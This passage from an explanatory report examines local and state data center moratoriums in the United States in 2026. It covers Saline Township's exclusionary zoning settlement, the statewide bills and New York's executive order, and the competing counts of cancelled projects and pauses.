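Texas Township passed its 12-month pause later that month. In July, Wixom's council unanimously refused to lift an existing pause (Planet Detroit, 2026). Other places kept approving projects. In October, Van Buren Township's planning commission approved the site plan for a 1-gigawatt Google data center near the Detroit airport, the project's last major permitting hurdle (House, 2026, *Township vote paves way for Michigan’s second hyperscale data center*).

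A National Law Review article sympathetic to developers described many of the state's pauses as "preemptive." A community that passes a pause before it receives any applications delays fewer owners, but it has less evidence about what it needs to regulate.

Christopher Patterson, a lawyer who advises Michigan municipalities, told Michigan Public that six months to a year could be a "pretty tight timeline" for writing rules. Williamstown Township passed a one-year pause in February. In August, with about six months of the pause left, its planning commission voted 9–0 to postpone its draft rules and compare them with a model from the Michigan Townships Association, according to draft minutes cited in Baldori Law's *Michigan Data Center Tracker*.

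### What the Michigan legislature had done

Michigan exempts qualifying data centers from its 6% sales and use tax on construction materials and equipment, according to Michigan Public's *As data centers expand in Michigan, so do environmental and economic concerns* (2026). A company buying $10 billion of eligible servers would save $600 million. BridgeDetroit reported that the tax breaks drew developers to places such as Howell Township, where board member Tim Boal had barely known what a data center was a year earlier.

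Two Michigan House bills, HB 5594 and HB 5595, would stop local governments and the state's utility regulator from approving data centers until April 2027. As of 8 June, neither had advanced beyond introduction, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026). State senators proposed a one-year pause and, in separate bills, stricter requirements for projects. Bills that do not pass by the end of 2026 expire with the two-year session. If the House bills passed in December, their pause would last only about four months.

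WKAR reported in February that a package of data center bills had sponsors from both parties but faced significant hurdles because Governor Gretchen Whitmer supported attracting the projects.

### Michigan's rule against excluding a land use

Section 207 of the *Michigan Zoning Enabling Act* (2006) bars zoning that has the effect of "totally prohibiting the establishment of a land use" if there is a demonstrated need for that use in the community or the surrounding area. The rule does not apply if the use is unlawful or the community has no appropriate place for it.

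The word "totally" allows some local restrictions. A township could allow data centers in one industrial district and keep them off farmland. Its position would be weaker if its ordinance allowed them only in an industrial district but its zoning map put no land in that district. A township with no large power line and no adequate water supply might be able to show that it had no appropriate location.

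Michigan has had this kind of rule since 1978, according to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan, a policy research group. Legislators passed it because local governments were keeping out low-income housing such as mobile homes. The group says it is unclear whether developers of very large data centers could show a local or even statewide need. People need housing near their jobs and families, but a data center in Ohio can serve users in Michigan. A developer could reply that some services need computers nearby, or that Michigan businesses need more capacity. That argument would be stronger for a small data center serving a local hospital than for a campus that trains AI models for worldwide use.

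A short pause is not normally a total prohibition, because applications can resume when it ends. But if a township kept renewing its pause without writing rules, a developer could argue that the pause had become a total prohibition.

### How Saline Township got a data center it had refused

Saline Township is a farming community of 2,277 people near Ann Arbor. On 10 September 2025, its board voted 4–1 against rezoning 575 acres of farmland for a data center proposed by Related Digital. Treasurer Jennifer Zink said the project conflicted with the township's master plan and that emergency services were not prepared for it, according to Planet Detroit (2025).

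The landowners and a company affiliated with Related Digital sued the township two days later, accusing it of exclusionary zoning. The township had an industrial classification that would permit a data center but had not applied it to any land. Related Digital's lawyers called the classification "mere window dressing," according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*.

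David Landry, a lawyer for the township, told residents that the plaintiffs had evidence of a demonstrated need. He said the surrounding area could reasonably include all of Washtenaw County, according to The Sun Times News. The plaintiffs warned that they might add a claim for damages to the landowners. Township attorney Fred Lucas mentioned a $50 million judgment against another Michigan township but called such an outcome "rare."

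Lucas was apparently referring to a 2025 federal judgment for wineries in Peninsula Township. That case concerned limits on how the wineries could operate, so it was weak evidence of what Saline Township might owe for refusing a rezoning. Still, a judgment that large would have amounted to about $22,000 for each of Saline Township's 2,277 residents.

In October, after a two-hour closed meeting, the board voted 4–1 to settle. Only Supervisor James Marion voted against it. The resulting consent judgment, a settlement that a judge makes into a court order, let the data center use 250 acres. The developer agreed to:

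- pay $8 million for fire services, $4 million for farmland preservation and $2 million for community projects
- avoid using water for cooling and keep noise to 55 decibels
- preserve the rest of the site and never expand the data center
- restore the land if the data center closes.

Lucas called the settlement "the lesser of two evils" and said the township would not have received these protections if it had lost in court. Resident Tim Bruneau thought the township should have asked for much more or kept fighting. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether there was a demonstrated need for the data center. The township had a real argument on that question, but would have risked damages by testing it in court.

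A pause could have helped if the township had passed it before Related Digital applied. Officials could have used the time to choose some land for industrial use, perhaps near existing roads and power lines, and set standards for it. Instead, the board refused the rezoning while the map showed no industrial land, which gave the company a clear decision to challenge.

### The dispute after the settlement

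On 14 January 2026, the board rezoned the site as industrial, as the court had ordered. Two weeks later it restored the agricultural zoning, which blocked a referendum residents wanted, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Saline Township residents frustrated after zoning vote blocks referendum* (2026). Michigan voters can petition for a referendum on a township rezoning, but they cannot use one to overturn a court judgment. The developers said they would proceed under the judgment regardless of the zoning.

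A judge also refused to let resident Kathryn Haushalter intervene in the case, Planet Detroit reported. She had argued that the township violated the Open Meetings Act by failing to vote on the settlement in public.

On 1 June, Whitmer and company executives celebrated the start of construction on The Barn, a data center that Oracle and OpenAI will use. About 700 union workers were due to build it under a labor agreement (Obando, 2026, *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*). WKAR reported that the data center would use as much electricity as about 1.1 million homes, or a quarter of the utility DTE's current load.

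On 10 June, the township paused industrial development for one year while it wrote new zoning rules, according to The Sun Times News' *Saline Township Approves Industrial Moratorium as Data Center Work Continues* (2026). Lucas had hoped that one industrial site would protect the township from another exclusionary zoning lawsuit. The Barn may partly protect it against a claim about data centers, but a developer of another industrial use could still claim exclusionary zoning unless the township zones some land for industry.

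### A tax break that grew ninefold

The consent judgment also required the township to grant a 12-year, 50% property tax break. The project's reported cost was $7 billion in January, $16 billion in June and $43 billion in July. At $43 billion, the tax break would be worth $147 million a year, according to Gardner (2026), in *As data centers grow in Michigan, officials ask*.

On 14 July, the board approved the tax break for only $4.8 billion of the project's value. That limit would have cut the benefit to less than $20 million a year, according to Bridge Michigan's *Massive data center wins local tax break*. Three days later, the board voted 5–0 to remove the limit. Landry had advised that the judgment required the full exemption and that the township could not use taxes to try to stop construction, according to WEMU's *Saline Township reverses course, gives full tax break to Oracle* (2026).

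Each year, the full tax break is worth more than ten times the developer's one-time payments of $14 million. The local bodies would still collect the other half of the tax, and the annual saving should fall as the servers lose value. But a community negotiating a similar settlement should limit a tax break in dollars as well as in years and percentages. Otherwise, the cost can rise with the project's value after officials have lost the power to refuse it.

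### The statewide pauses

The Rockefeller Institute found that fourteen states had considered a data center moratorium by June. The proposals ranged in scope from all data centers to only those of 100 MW or more.

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide pause. LD 307 would have stopped data centers of more than 20 MW until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April because it did not exempt a project at a former paper mill in Jay. Mills supported a temporary pause and said she would have signed the bill with that exemption. In November, voters in several Maine communities backed local pauses instead.

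New York's legislature passed its Responsible Data Center Development Act on 4 June, by 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The bill would place a one-year pause on permits for data centers of 20 MW or more. It would also create separate electric and water rates for large data centers and require public hearings before future permits.

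Governor Kathy Hochul neither signed nor vetoed the bill. On 14 July, she issued Executive Order No. 62, which pauses some state environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more. A member of Hochul's staff called the bill complicated and said an order was the fastest way to act, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

New York's order applies only to projects that need certain discretionary permits from the Department of Environmental Conservation. It has no fixed end date and lasts until another agency finishes a statewide environmental review, which Hochul expected to take about a year. Early coverage made the order sound broader. ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026), an Associated Press report, said no large data centers could be built for up to a year.

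The bill and the order also exempt different projects (DLA Piper, *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York*, 2026). The order exempts applications that the environmental agency had already declared complete, while the bill would exempt projects already under construction. A 60 MW project with a complete application but no construction would therefore be exempt from the order but not from the bill.

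The order and local pauses apply separately, so a town can pause a 30 MW data center that falls below the state threshold, and the state can hold up a 300 MW project that a town has approved. Cuddy & Feder's *New York’s First in Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium* (2026) notes that towns can still pass their own pauses, as Orangetown did in August.

On 2 December, state senator Kristen Gonzalez spoke at a rally as advocates pressed Governor Hochul to sign the bill, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026). The legislature had not yet formally delivered the bill to her, a step that can take months in New York.

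In South Carolina, 21 House members sponsored *H. 5286* (South Carolina General Assembly, 2026), which would have barred state and local governments from giving final approval to new data centers until 1 January 2028. The bill covers tax incentives as well as permits, and it defines data centers by equipment handling at least 1 MW. It has no exemption for projects that already have some approvals, so it could have provoked disputes over vested rights. The House sent it to the Ways and Means Committee on 26 February, and it went no further. By October, 13 counties had passed their own pauses, six of them in September (OToole, 2026, *AI data center fights spread from counties to campaign trail*).

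Georgia's HB 1059 would have stopped local governments from permitting data centers of any size until December 2028. On 8 June, about two months after the end of the state's usual session, the Rockefeller Institute still listed the bill as only introduced. Sponsors would need to introduce a new bill in 2027.

| Measure | Size covered | What it would pause | Planned end | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
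| Maine LD 307 | More than 20 MW | New data centers | November 2027 | Vetoed 24 April |
| New York bill A11560 | 20 MW or more | New permits | After one year | Passed 4 June; unsigned on 2 December |
| New York Executive Order 62 | 50 MW or more | Some state environmental permits | When the state review ends | In force since 14 July |
| South Carolina H. 5286 | At least 1 MW | Final approvals and incentives | 1 January 2028 | Stuck in committee |
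| Georgia HB 1059 | Any size | Local permits | December 2028 | Introduced only |
| Michigan HB 5594 and 5595 | Any size | Local and utility regulator approvals | April 2027 | Introduced only, as of June |

### Why legislatures moved more slowly

Many legislatures were not in session when local opposition grew over the summer. South Carolina's regular session ends in May, Georgia's usually ends around the start of April, and New York's runs from January to June. A county council that meets twice a month can respond much sooner. But session length doesn't explain why the state has not acted in Michigan, where the legislature meets throughout the year.

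Existing tax incentives better explain why Michigan's legislature has not passed a statewide pause. The state had recently offered companies a tax exemption to build data centers, and a pause would have delayed the investment it was trying to attract. Repealing the exemption could also draw complaints from companies that had relied on it.

Republicans controlled Michigan's House and Democrats controlled its Senate, so any bill needed support from both parties. Party division explains less in Maine and New York, where Democrats held both legislatures and both governorships, but the governors would not accept the bills as passed.

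The industry also has an advantage in state capitals because it can concentrate its lobbying on a governor and a few legislative leaders. Local pauses make lobbying more complex by forcing companies to lobby hundreds of governments, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). It is hard to tell, however, how much lobbying affected any particular bill.

Legislators were still trying to regulate data centers in other ways. By February, they had filed more than 300 bills in 30 states, compared with fewer than 200 in all of 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers* (2026). Utah restricted local tax subsidies for large data centers in March. In July, New Jersey created a separate process for setting data center electricity rates, according to readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026), a release from advocates who wanted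 New York to follow. Such laws can protect people outside the host town without stopping construction.

### Should states or local governments decide?

A data center can affect people who have no vote in the town that approves it, by raising wholesale electricity prices across the grid or using water that towns downstream need. A state can consider these effects together, while a town that rejects a project may just shift it to a neighboring town.

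States also have more staff and money than local governments. The petition *NY Just Passed a Moratorium on Data Centers* argues that volunteer planning boards are no match for billion-dollar companies. Saline Township's quick settlement partly supports that argument. Local officials sometimes ask for state help. Rockland County, which contains Orangetown, urged Hochul to sign the New York bill, according to News 12's *Calls grow in Rockland for Gov. Hochul to sign Responsible Data Center* (2026).

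Developers could benefit from state rules too. A company comparing several towns may find that each defines a data center differently and sets its own size limits and noise standards. One set of rules would make the company's costs easier to predict, even if the rules were strict.

Local governments know more about a particular site. They can judge whether trucks will pass a school, how close the generators will be to homes and whether volunteer firefighters can handle a battery fire. Residents can also question their town board directly. In St. Lawrence County, New York, a developer has proposed a 635 MW data center near Massena. County legislators passed a resolution in June that affirmed local authority over siting and urged towns to consider pauses.

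A statewide pause also blocks projects in places that want them. A town that has lost a mill may accept more noise in exchange for tax revenue than a wealthy suburb would.

The strongest case is for dividing authority between states and local governments. States are better placed to set electricity rates, limit withdrawals from shared rivers and control air pollution, while local governments can decide where a data center may go and how close it can be to homes. New York's order partly follows this division by pausing state permits but not local approvals. But its 50 MW threshold excludes many projects that could still strain a local water or electricity system.

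### State preemption

Debates about preemption are usually about whether a state should stop local governments from blocking data centers. West Virginia did so in 2025, and New Hampshire declined to. West Virginia's law exempts certain large data centers from local zoning and noise rules and sends most of their property tax revenue away from the host county.

A state can also preempt local governments by stopping them from approving data centers, as the Michigan, Georgia and South Carolina bills would have done. A later legislature could use the same power to require approvals, which is a risk for opponents who support a statewide pause because it blocks local approvals.

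Pennsylvania's HB 2533 would impose a three-year pause on data centers of 25 MW or more and let municipalities prohibit them, according to the Rockefeller Institute. That power could remove much of the legal risk of a local ban in a state whose courts look closely at exclusionary zoning. As of June, the bill had not moved past introduction.

### The federal position

In July 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for AI data centers needing more than 100 MW and to make federal land available. The Department of Energy then chose four of its sites for possible data centers, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina. Local zoning generally has less force on federal land, so a county pause might not stop a project there.

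On private land, faster federal permits do not replace a town's approval. A developer might get a federal wetlands permit sooner and still have to wait for a local pause to end.

Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws called for legislation to preempt many of them, but told officials not to propose preempting lawful state rules on data center infrastructure, except through general permitting reforms. A developer could not use the order by itself to overturn a local pause.

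Congress could go further. It already limits local power over cell towers. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 lets local governments regulate where towers go but bars them from effectively prohibiting wireless service. In 2018, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the act generally bars moratoriums on telecommunications equipment. A similar law for data centers could let towns regulate setbacks and noise but stop them from pausing applications.

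In September 2025, two members of Congress, Democrat Jim Costa of California and Republican Blake Moore of Utah, introduced a bill that would require three federal departments to study how data centers affect rural areas. The bill would give local officials better evidence but would not change their power to approve or pause a project.

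## Judging whether the pauses stopped or moved construction

Developers canceled at least $260 billion of planned US data centers between January and early October 2026 after sustained local opposition, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Construction in the main data center markets still reached a record in the first half of the year. Opponents clearly helped stop some projects, but many of those might have failed anyway. Opponents also used other tools besides pauses, and no national count isolates the effect of the pauses.

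### What the project counts include

Heatmap Pro, the data service of the news site Heatmap, counts projects that developers canceled after local opposition. Its staff survey public officials, regulatory filings and local media. They found two in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025. Gizmodo reported that the 25 projects would have drawn 4.7 gigawatts. Heatmap considers its $260 billion total for planned costs an undercount because only about 60% of projects disclose them.

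10a Labs' Data Center Watch produced the widely quoted estimate that 75 projects worth about $130 billion were "blocked or delayed" in the first quarter of 2026. The estimate, published in *Q1 2026*, counts a project that lost a few months the same as one its developer abandoned. The group sells its project-level data, which makes it hard for anyone else to separate the delayed projects from the abandoned ones.

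Counts differ greatly depending on whether they cover stalled projects or only cancelled ones. For 2025, Data Center Watch counted at least 48 blocked or stalled projects worth $156 billion, according to Fortune (2026), almost twice as many as Heatmap's 25 cancellations. People also change the wording when they repeat the numbers. Teirstein and Yoder wrote that the 75 projects were "stalled or blocked" and did not say who had counted them.

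Community opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to a count by Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Johnson gives the total value of stopped projects since 2024 as $271 million, but this must be an error and should be $271 billion, because Relae valued the third quarter alone at $64 billion.

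Heatmap's figure for the same quarter was about $130 billion, twice Relae's. One project as large as Saline Township's, which had a reported cost of $43 billion by July, could account for about two-thirds of the difference. The number of projects is therefore a steadier measure of the trend than their total value.

Relae's count is also the most useful for judging pauses, because it gives the reason each project failed. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 projects, zoning bans stopped four, and developers withdrew five, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). Some of the zoning bans may have been temporary pauses, and a pause may have prompted some of the withdrawals. But the seven denials, the largest group, came from a council or board voting no, which local governments can often do without a pause.

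### How many places have paused

People still quoted Heatmap's figure of more than 60 local restrictions in the summer, but the article it comes from, *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash*, seems to date from January 2026, the month Microsoft pledged to pay more for its electricity. The figure includes restrictive ordinances as well as moratoriums.

In July, the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington research group, published a lower count. Its report, *Key Considerations for Data Center Development* (Tyndall, Cowie-Haskell and colleagues, 2026), gave a total of 54 local moratoriums but did not list them or explain the count. That total looks much too low, since Michigan and Georgia together had more than 54 by the end of June. The figure may have been months old when the center published it, because a vendor's blog post from early in the year, Introl's *US Data Center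 Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, already mentioned 54 local moratoriums.

At the other extreme, *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) listed 632 jurisdictions by 10 September. Adhikari's company, GatherGov, searches meeting records from more than 9,000 cities and counties. This method can find pauses in small towns that reporters miss, but it could also count pauses that a council discussed and never passed. The true number of pauses in force was probably well above 54 but below 632.

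Permanent bans are much rarer. In August, the National League of Cities listed three, in Monterey Park, California; Marshall County, Indiana; and St. Charles, Missouri, Route Fifty reported.

| Compiler | What it counts | Date or period | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | Projects canceled after local opposition | 2025 | 25 projects, 4.7 gigawatts | Gizmodo |
| Heatmap Pro | Projects canceled after local opposition | 2026, to early October | At least $260 billion | Heatmap |
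| Data Center Watch | Projects blocked or delayed | First quarter of 2026 | 75 projects, about $130 billion | Data Center Watch |
| Relae | Projects stopped by community opposition | Third quarter of 2026 | 16 projects, $64 billion | McLaren |
| Heatmap Pro | Local moratoriums and restrictive ordinances | About January 2026 | More than 60 | Heatmap |
| Bipartisan Policy Center | Local moratoriums | July 2026 | 54 | Tyndall and colleagues |
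| GatherGov | Pauses found in meeting records | 10 September 2026 | 632 | Adhikari |

In the second quarter, Data Center Watch's total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Those 45 were more than half of the large projects the group began tracking that quarter. The share of all new projects was probably smaller, because people who track opposition are more likely to hear about a project once neighbors object.

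### Many proposals fail without opposition

A canceled project counts as an effect of opposition only if the developer would otherwise have built it, and often the developer would not have. Peter Freed, Meta's former director of energy strategy, expected only about 10% of current proposals to result in a data center, Gizmodo reported.

Developers can announce a project long before they have power, financing or a tenant. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, describe a 5-gigawatt campus called Data City, whose developer promised 300 megawatts in 2026. They found no news of the project since its announcement and no sign of work in satellite images. If the local government had passed a pause and the developer had then withdrawn, a tracker might have credited opponents with stopping 5 gigawatts.

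The three work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data center forecasts to investors and technology companies. They consider a project fairly solid once it has at least two of three things: secured land, a definite source of power, and approved permits. They estimate that 311 of the 410 gigawatts of requests in the Texas grid operator's queue in April were for "phantom" data centers.

Measuring the effect of opposition requires comparing contested projects with similar uncontested ones. Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'* cites Heatmap data showing that residents or activists were contesting 99 of 770 planned data centers in January, and that developers eventually cancel about 40% of projects that face sustained opposition. By October, Heatmap put that share at about half. Neither source gives the cancellation rate for the other 671 projects. Opposition would appear to have a large effect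 if that rate were 10%, and none if it were also 40%.

Even that comparison could be misleading. Residents may be more likely to fight projects that seem close to construction, which would have had a better than average chance of being built without opposition. Or residents may object most to badly planned projects that would have failed anyway.

Suppose developers cancel ten contested projects. Six had no power supply or tenant and would have failed anyway, and two of the other four move to another state. Opponents would have kept four data centers out of their communities but reduced national construction by two.

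Known cancellations often have several causes. Fortune (2026) reported that the developer Natelli cited zoning changes when it withdrew a 250 MW plan in Wake County, North Carolina, but protests had come first. In Prince William County, Virginia, residents and a preservation group used the courts, not a pause, to stop a 2,100-acre project near the Manassas battlefield. QTS and Compass gave up the project after an appeals court upheld a ruling against the rezoning. The county had supported the project and spent over $1.7 million defending it against lawsuits, according to the University of Florida.

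### Evidence that projects moved

Lawyers for developers often warn that a pause will send investment elsewhere. Robert Montejo of the firm Duane Morris told S&P Global (2026) that broad moratoriums can lead developers "to shift projects to competing jurisdictions." According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, a developer withdraws before a formal vote so that opponents elsewhere can't cite a rejection, then files in a friendlier county, changes the design or looks for land where fewer officials have to approve the project.

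Pauses could plausibly move construction elsewhere, but few cases are documented. The AI Now Institute, which supports pauses, says a project that met resistance in Memphis moved across the state line. It seems to mean xAI's expansion into Southaven, Mississippi. The company kept its Memphis data center, so this looks more like an expansion than a full relocation. The case still shows why a boundary gives limited protection, since pollution from the Southaven turbines mostly affected people in Tennessee.

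A company can cancel a data center in one place and build in another without having relocated the project, because large developers hold land in many places at once. For example, QTS abandoned the Manassas project in July 2026 while it was building its campus in York County, South Carolina. But York County had approved incentives for that campus in 2023, so QTS had planned it well before leaving Manassas. A new application filed after the withdrawal, for a similar amount of power and the same customer, would be better evidence of relocation.

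Some places still welcome data centers. Cheyenne, Wyoming, continued to do so as other cities paused them, according to Kiowa County Press' *More cities are pressing pause on data centers as local backlash grows*. But developers have fewer easy alternatives than before. By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, Aton reported. A developer turned away by one county may find that its neighbors have paused too, as in northwest Iowa.

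### What happened to total construction

The real estate firm CBRE found 7,481 MW under construction in the primary markets in the first half of 2026, up 24.8% and above the previous record of 6,350 MW, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*. Existing supply in those markets grew 33.7% in a year to 10,903 MW. Only 1.4% of that supply was vacant, and customers had leased 80.4% of the capacity under construction.

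The $260 billion in canceled projects that Heatmap counted would amount to about 8,700 MW at the Maryland ratepayer advocate's estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt. That is more than CBRE's total under construction, but CBRE's figure leaves out much of the country's data center construction. SemiAnalysis estimates that two of the largest technology companies alone had more than 5,000 MW under construction for their own use. Developers would also have built the canceled projects over many years.

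It is fairer to compare the $260 billion with a longer pipeline. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* puts the 3,146 US data center projects due to start construction between 2026 and 2030 at about $3 trillion. The $260 billion is about 9% of that. Both totals include speculative projects, so the share among realistic ones could be higher or lower.

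Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that pauses have had almost no effect on construction. Over six months, they changed their forecast for the end of 2026 by about 1% for data centers that the largest technology companies build for themselves, and by less than 5% for those that companies lease to others. They note that four Indiana counties with moratoriums had no data centers and at most early-stage plans, and that Maine, where the governor vetoed a statewide pause, had less than 5 MW planned. Bisnow reported that Mansfield, Massachusetts, passed a ban although no developer had shown interest.

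They are convincing about 2026, but that year is a poor test of new pauses because, by their own account, a project can take more than four years from land purchase to opening. Most data centers opening in 2026 were approved before the June votes, and many pauses exempt projects already approved. If the pauses reduce construction, the effect should appear mainly from 2028.

### Local delay compared with power and equipment

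In February, the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30% to 50% of the 140 projects due to open in 2026 would be late. It named power constraints, community opposition and shortages of grid equipment as causes (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). More than a quarter of the projects due in 2025 had also been late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that Sightline's database held only nine canceled projects at the time. Knuhtsen and colleagues dispute the forecast because they think Sightline missed much of the capacity under construction and took unrealistic announcements at face value.

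Knuhtsen and colleagues report that a grid connection takes seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, and that manufacturers quote three to five years for one component of large transformers. A company waiting four years for electricity may lose nothing from a one-year pause during that wait. The pause harms the company if it causes a missed deadline, as RCM Hill feared in Texas, or if power is ready and only the building permit is missing.

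Opposition and infrastructure problems can also delay a project together. Oracle and the developer STACK planned a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, with its own gas-fired power. State regulators postponed their decision on its air permits, ordered a public hearing and cited about 7,155 comments. Oracle switched from turbines to fuel cells, which also needed a new gas pipeline, but the state refused to let the pipeline cross its land and federal officials opened a longer review. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects 2029. Opponents slowed this well-funded project through state and federal permits, where a county pause would have had little influence.

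### How companies and investors responded

Technology companies have not cut their spending plans. In June, Teirstein and Yoder reported that four companies would spend $670 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. By October, Heatmap put the expected total for the largest technology companies at more than $800 billion, though Heatmap may have counted more companies.

The companies have made more promises about who pays for power. The White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge had over 200 signatories by July, including developers, utilities and states. It commits developers to pay their share of electricity costs, but it is not binding, according to Tyndall and colleagues.

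Some companies have paid for local infrastructure. Microsoft put $31 million into a water reuse plant in Quincy, Washington, and leases it to the city for $10 a year. Others offered benefits only after opposition had formed. Carbon Direct's *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026), a study of 46 canceled, stalled or withdrawn projects, describes developers' public communications as reactive. Caleb Max, who leads a trade group whose members include Oracle, told Heatmap the industry should admit that living beside a data center "is not an ideal situation."

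Developers have also gone to court and moved to places with fewer approval steps. They increasingly generate power on site, which may give neighbors a new reason to object.

Investors had begun to treat local politics as a financial risk before the June votes. In May, S&P Global (2026) wrote that legislation and public opinion were becoming central to choosing sites and valuing projects. The technology hedge fund Interconnected Capital runs a moratorium tracker, which showed more than 60 active pauses in June, according to the Miami Herald.

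By November, most projects due in 2027 were already progressing, while those planned for 2028 or later faced more regulatory risk, according to EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026). It named Texas and Georgia as high-risk states. The Texas rating was a sharp change from 2025, when Heatmap's review found no cancellations there from local opposition. The article is brief and does not explain the ratings, so it is weak evidence of what investors as a whole believed. The divide between 2027 and later projects does fit the long delay between a local approval and a finished building.

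### How a county can judge its own pause

County staff know the individual projects, so they can judge their pause better than the people who run a national tracker can. County staff should record where each project stands on the day the pause begins, because developers may later change their plans and explanations.

| Measure | What to record | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent rules | Whether new rules took effect before the pause ended | If the old code returned, the pause only bought time |
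| Known projects | Each project's land, power, permits and tenant at the start, and its status two years later | A project with no power or tenant may have failed anyway |
| Nearby applications | Filings in the county, its neighbors and similar counties farther away, before and during the pause | A rise only among neighbors suggests that projects moved |
| Final terms | Changes in power, water, noise limits and tax payments between the first proposal and the approval | Better terms can make a pause worthwhile even if the county approves the project |
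| Costs | Spending on staff, consultants and lawyers, plus taxes lost from projects that would probably have gone ahead | Counting taxes from every withdrawn proposal would exaggerate the loss |

Suppose a county received four data center applications in the year before its pause and none during it, while the total for its neighbors rose from six to nine. The three extra applications may be projects that moved. But if applications in similar counties farther away also rose by half, the neighbors' increase was probably part of a wider trend. With numbers this small, staff should also call the applicants and ask why they chose their sites.

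The county can compare its final terms with those in agreements elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* analyzes ten signed agreements between local governments and developers, some of which are hard to find without a public records request. A county or city that had no applications, such as the cities of Milton and Lawrence, can't claim that its pause stopped or improved a project, but it can still judge the pause by whether it has workable rules when the first developer arrives.
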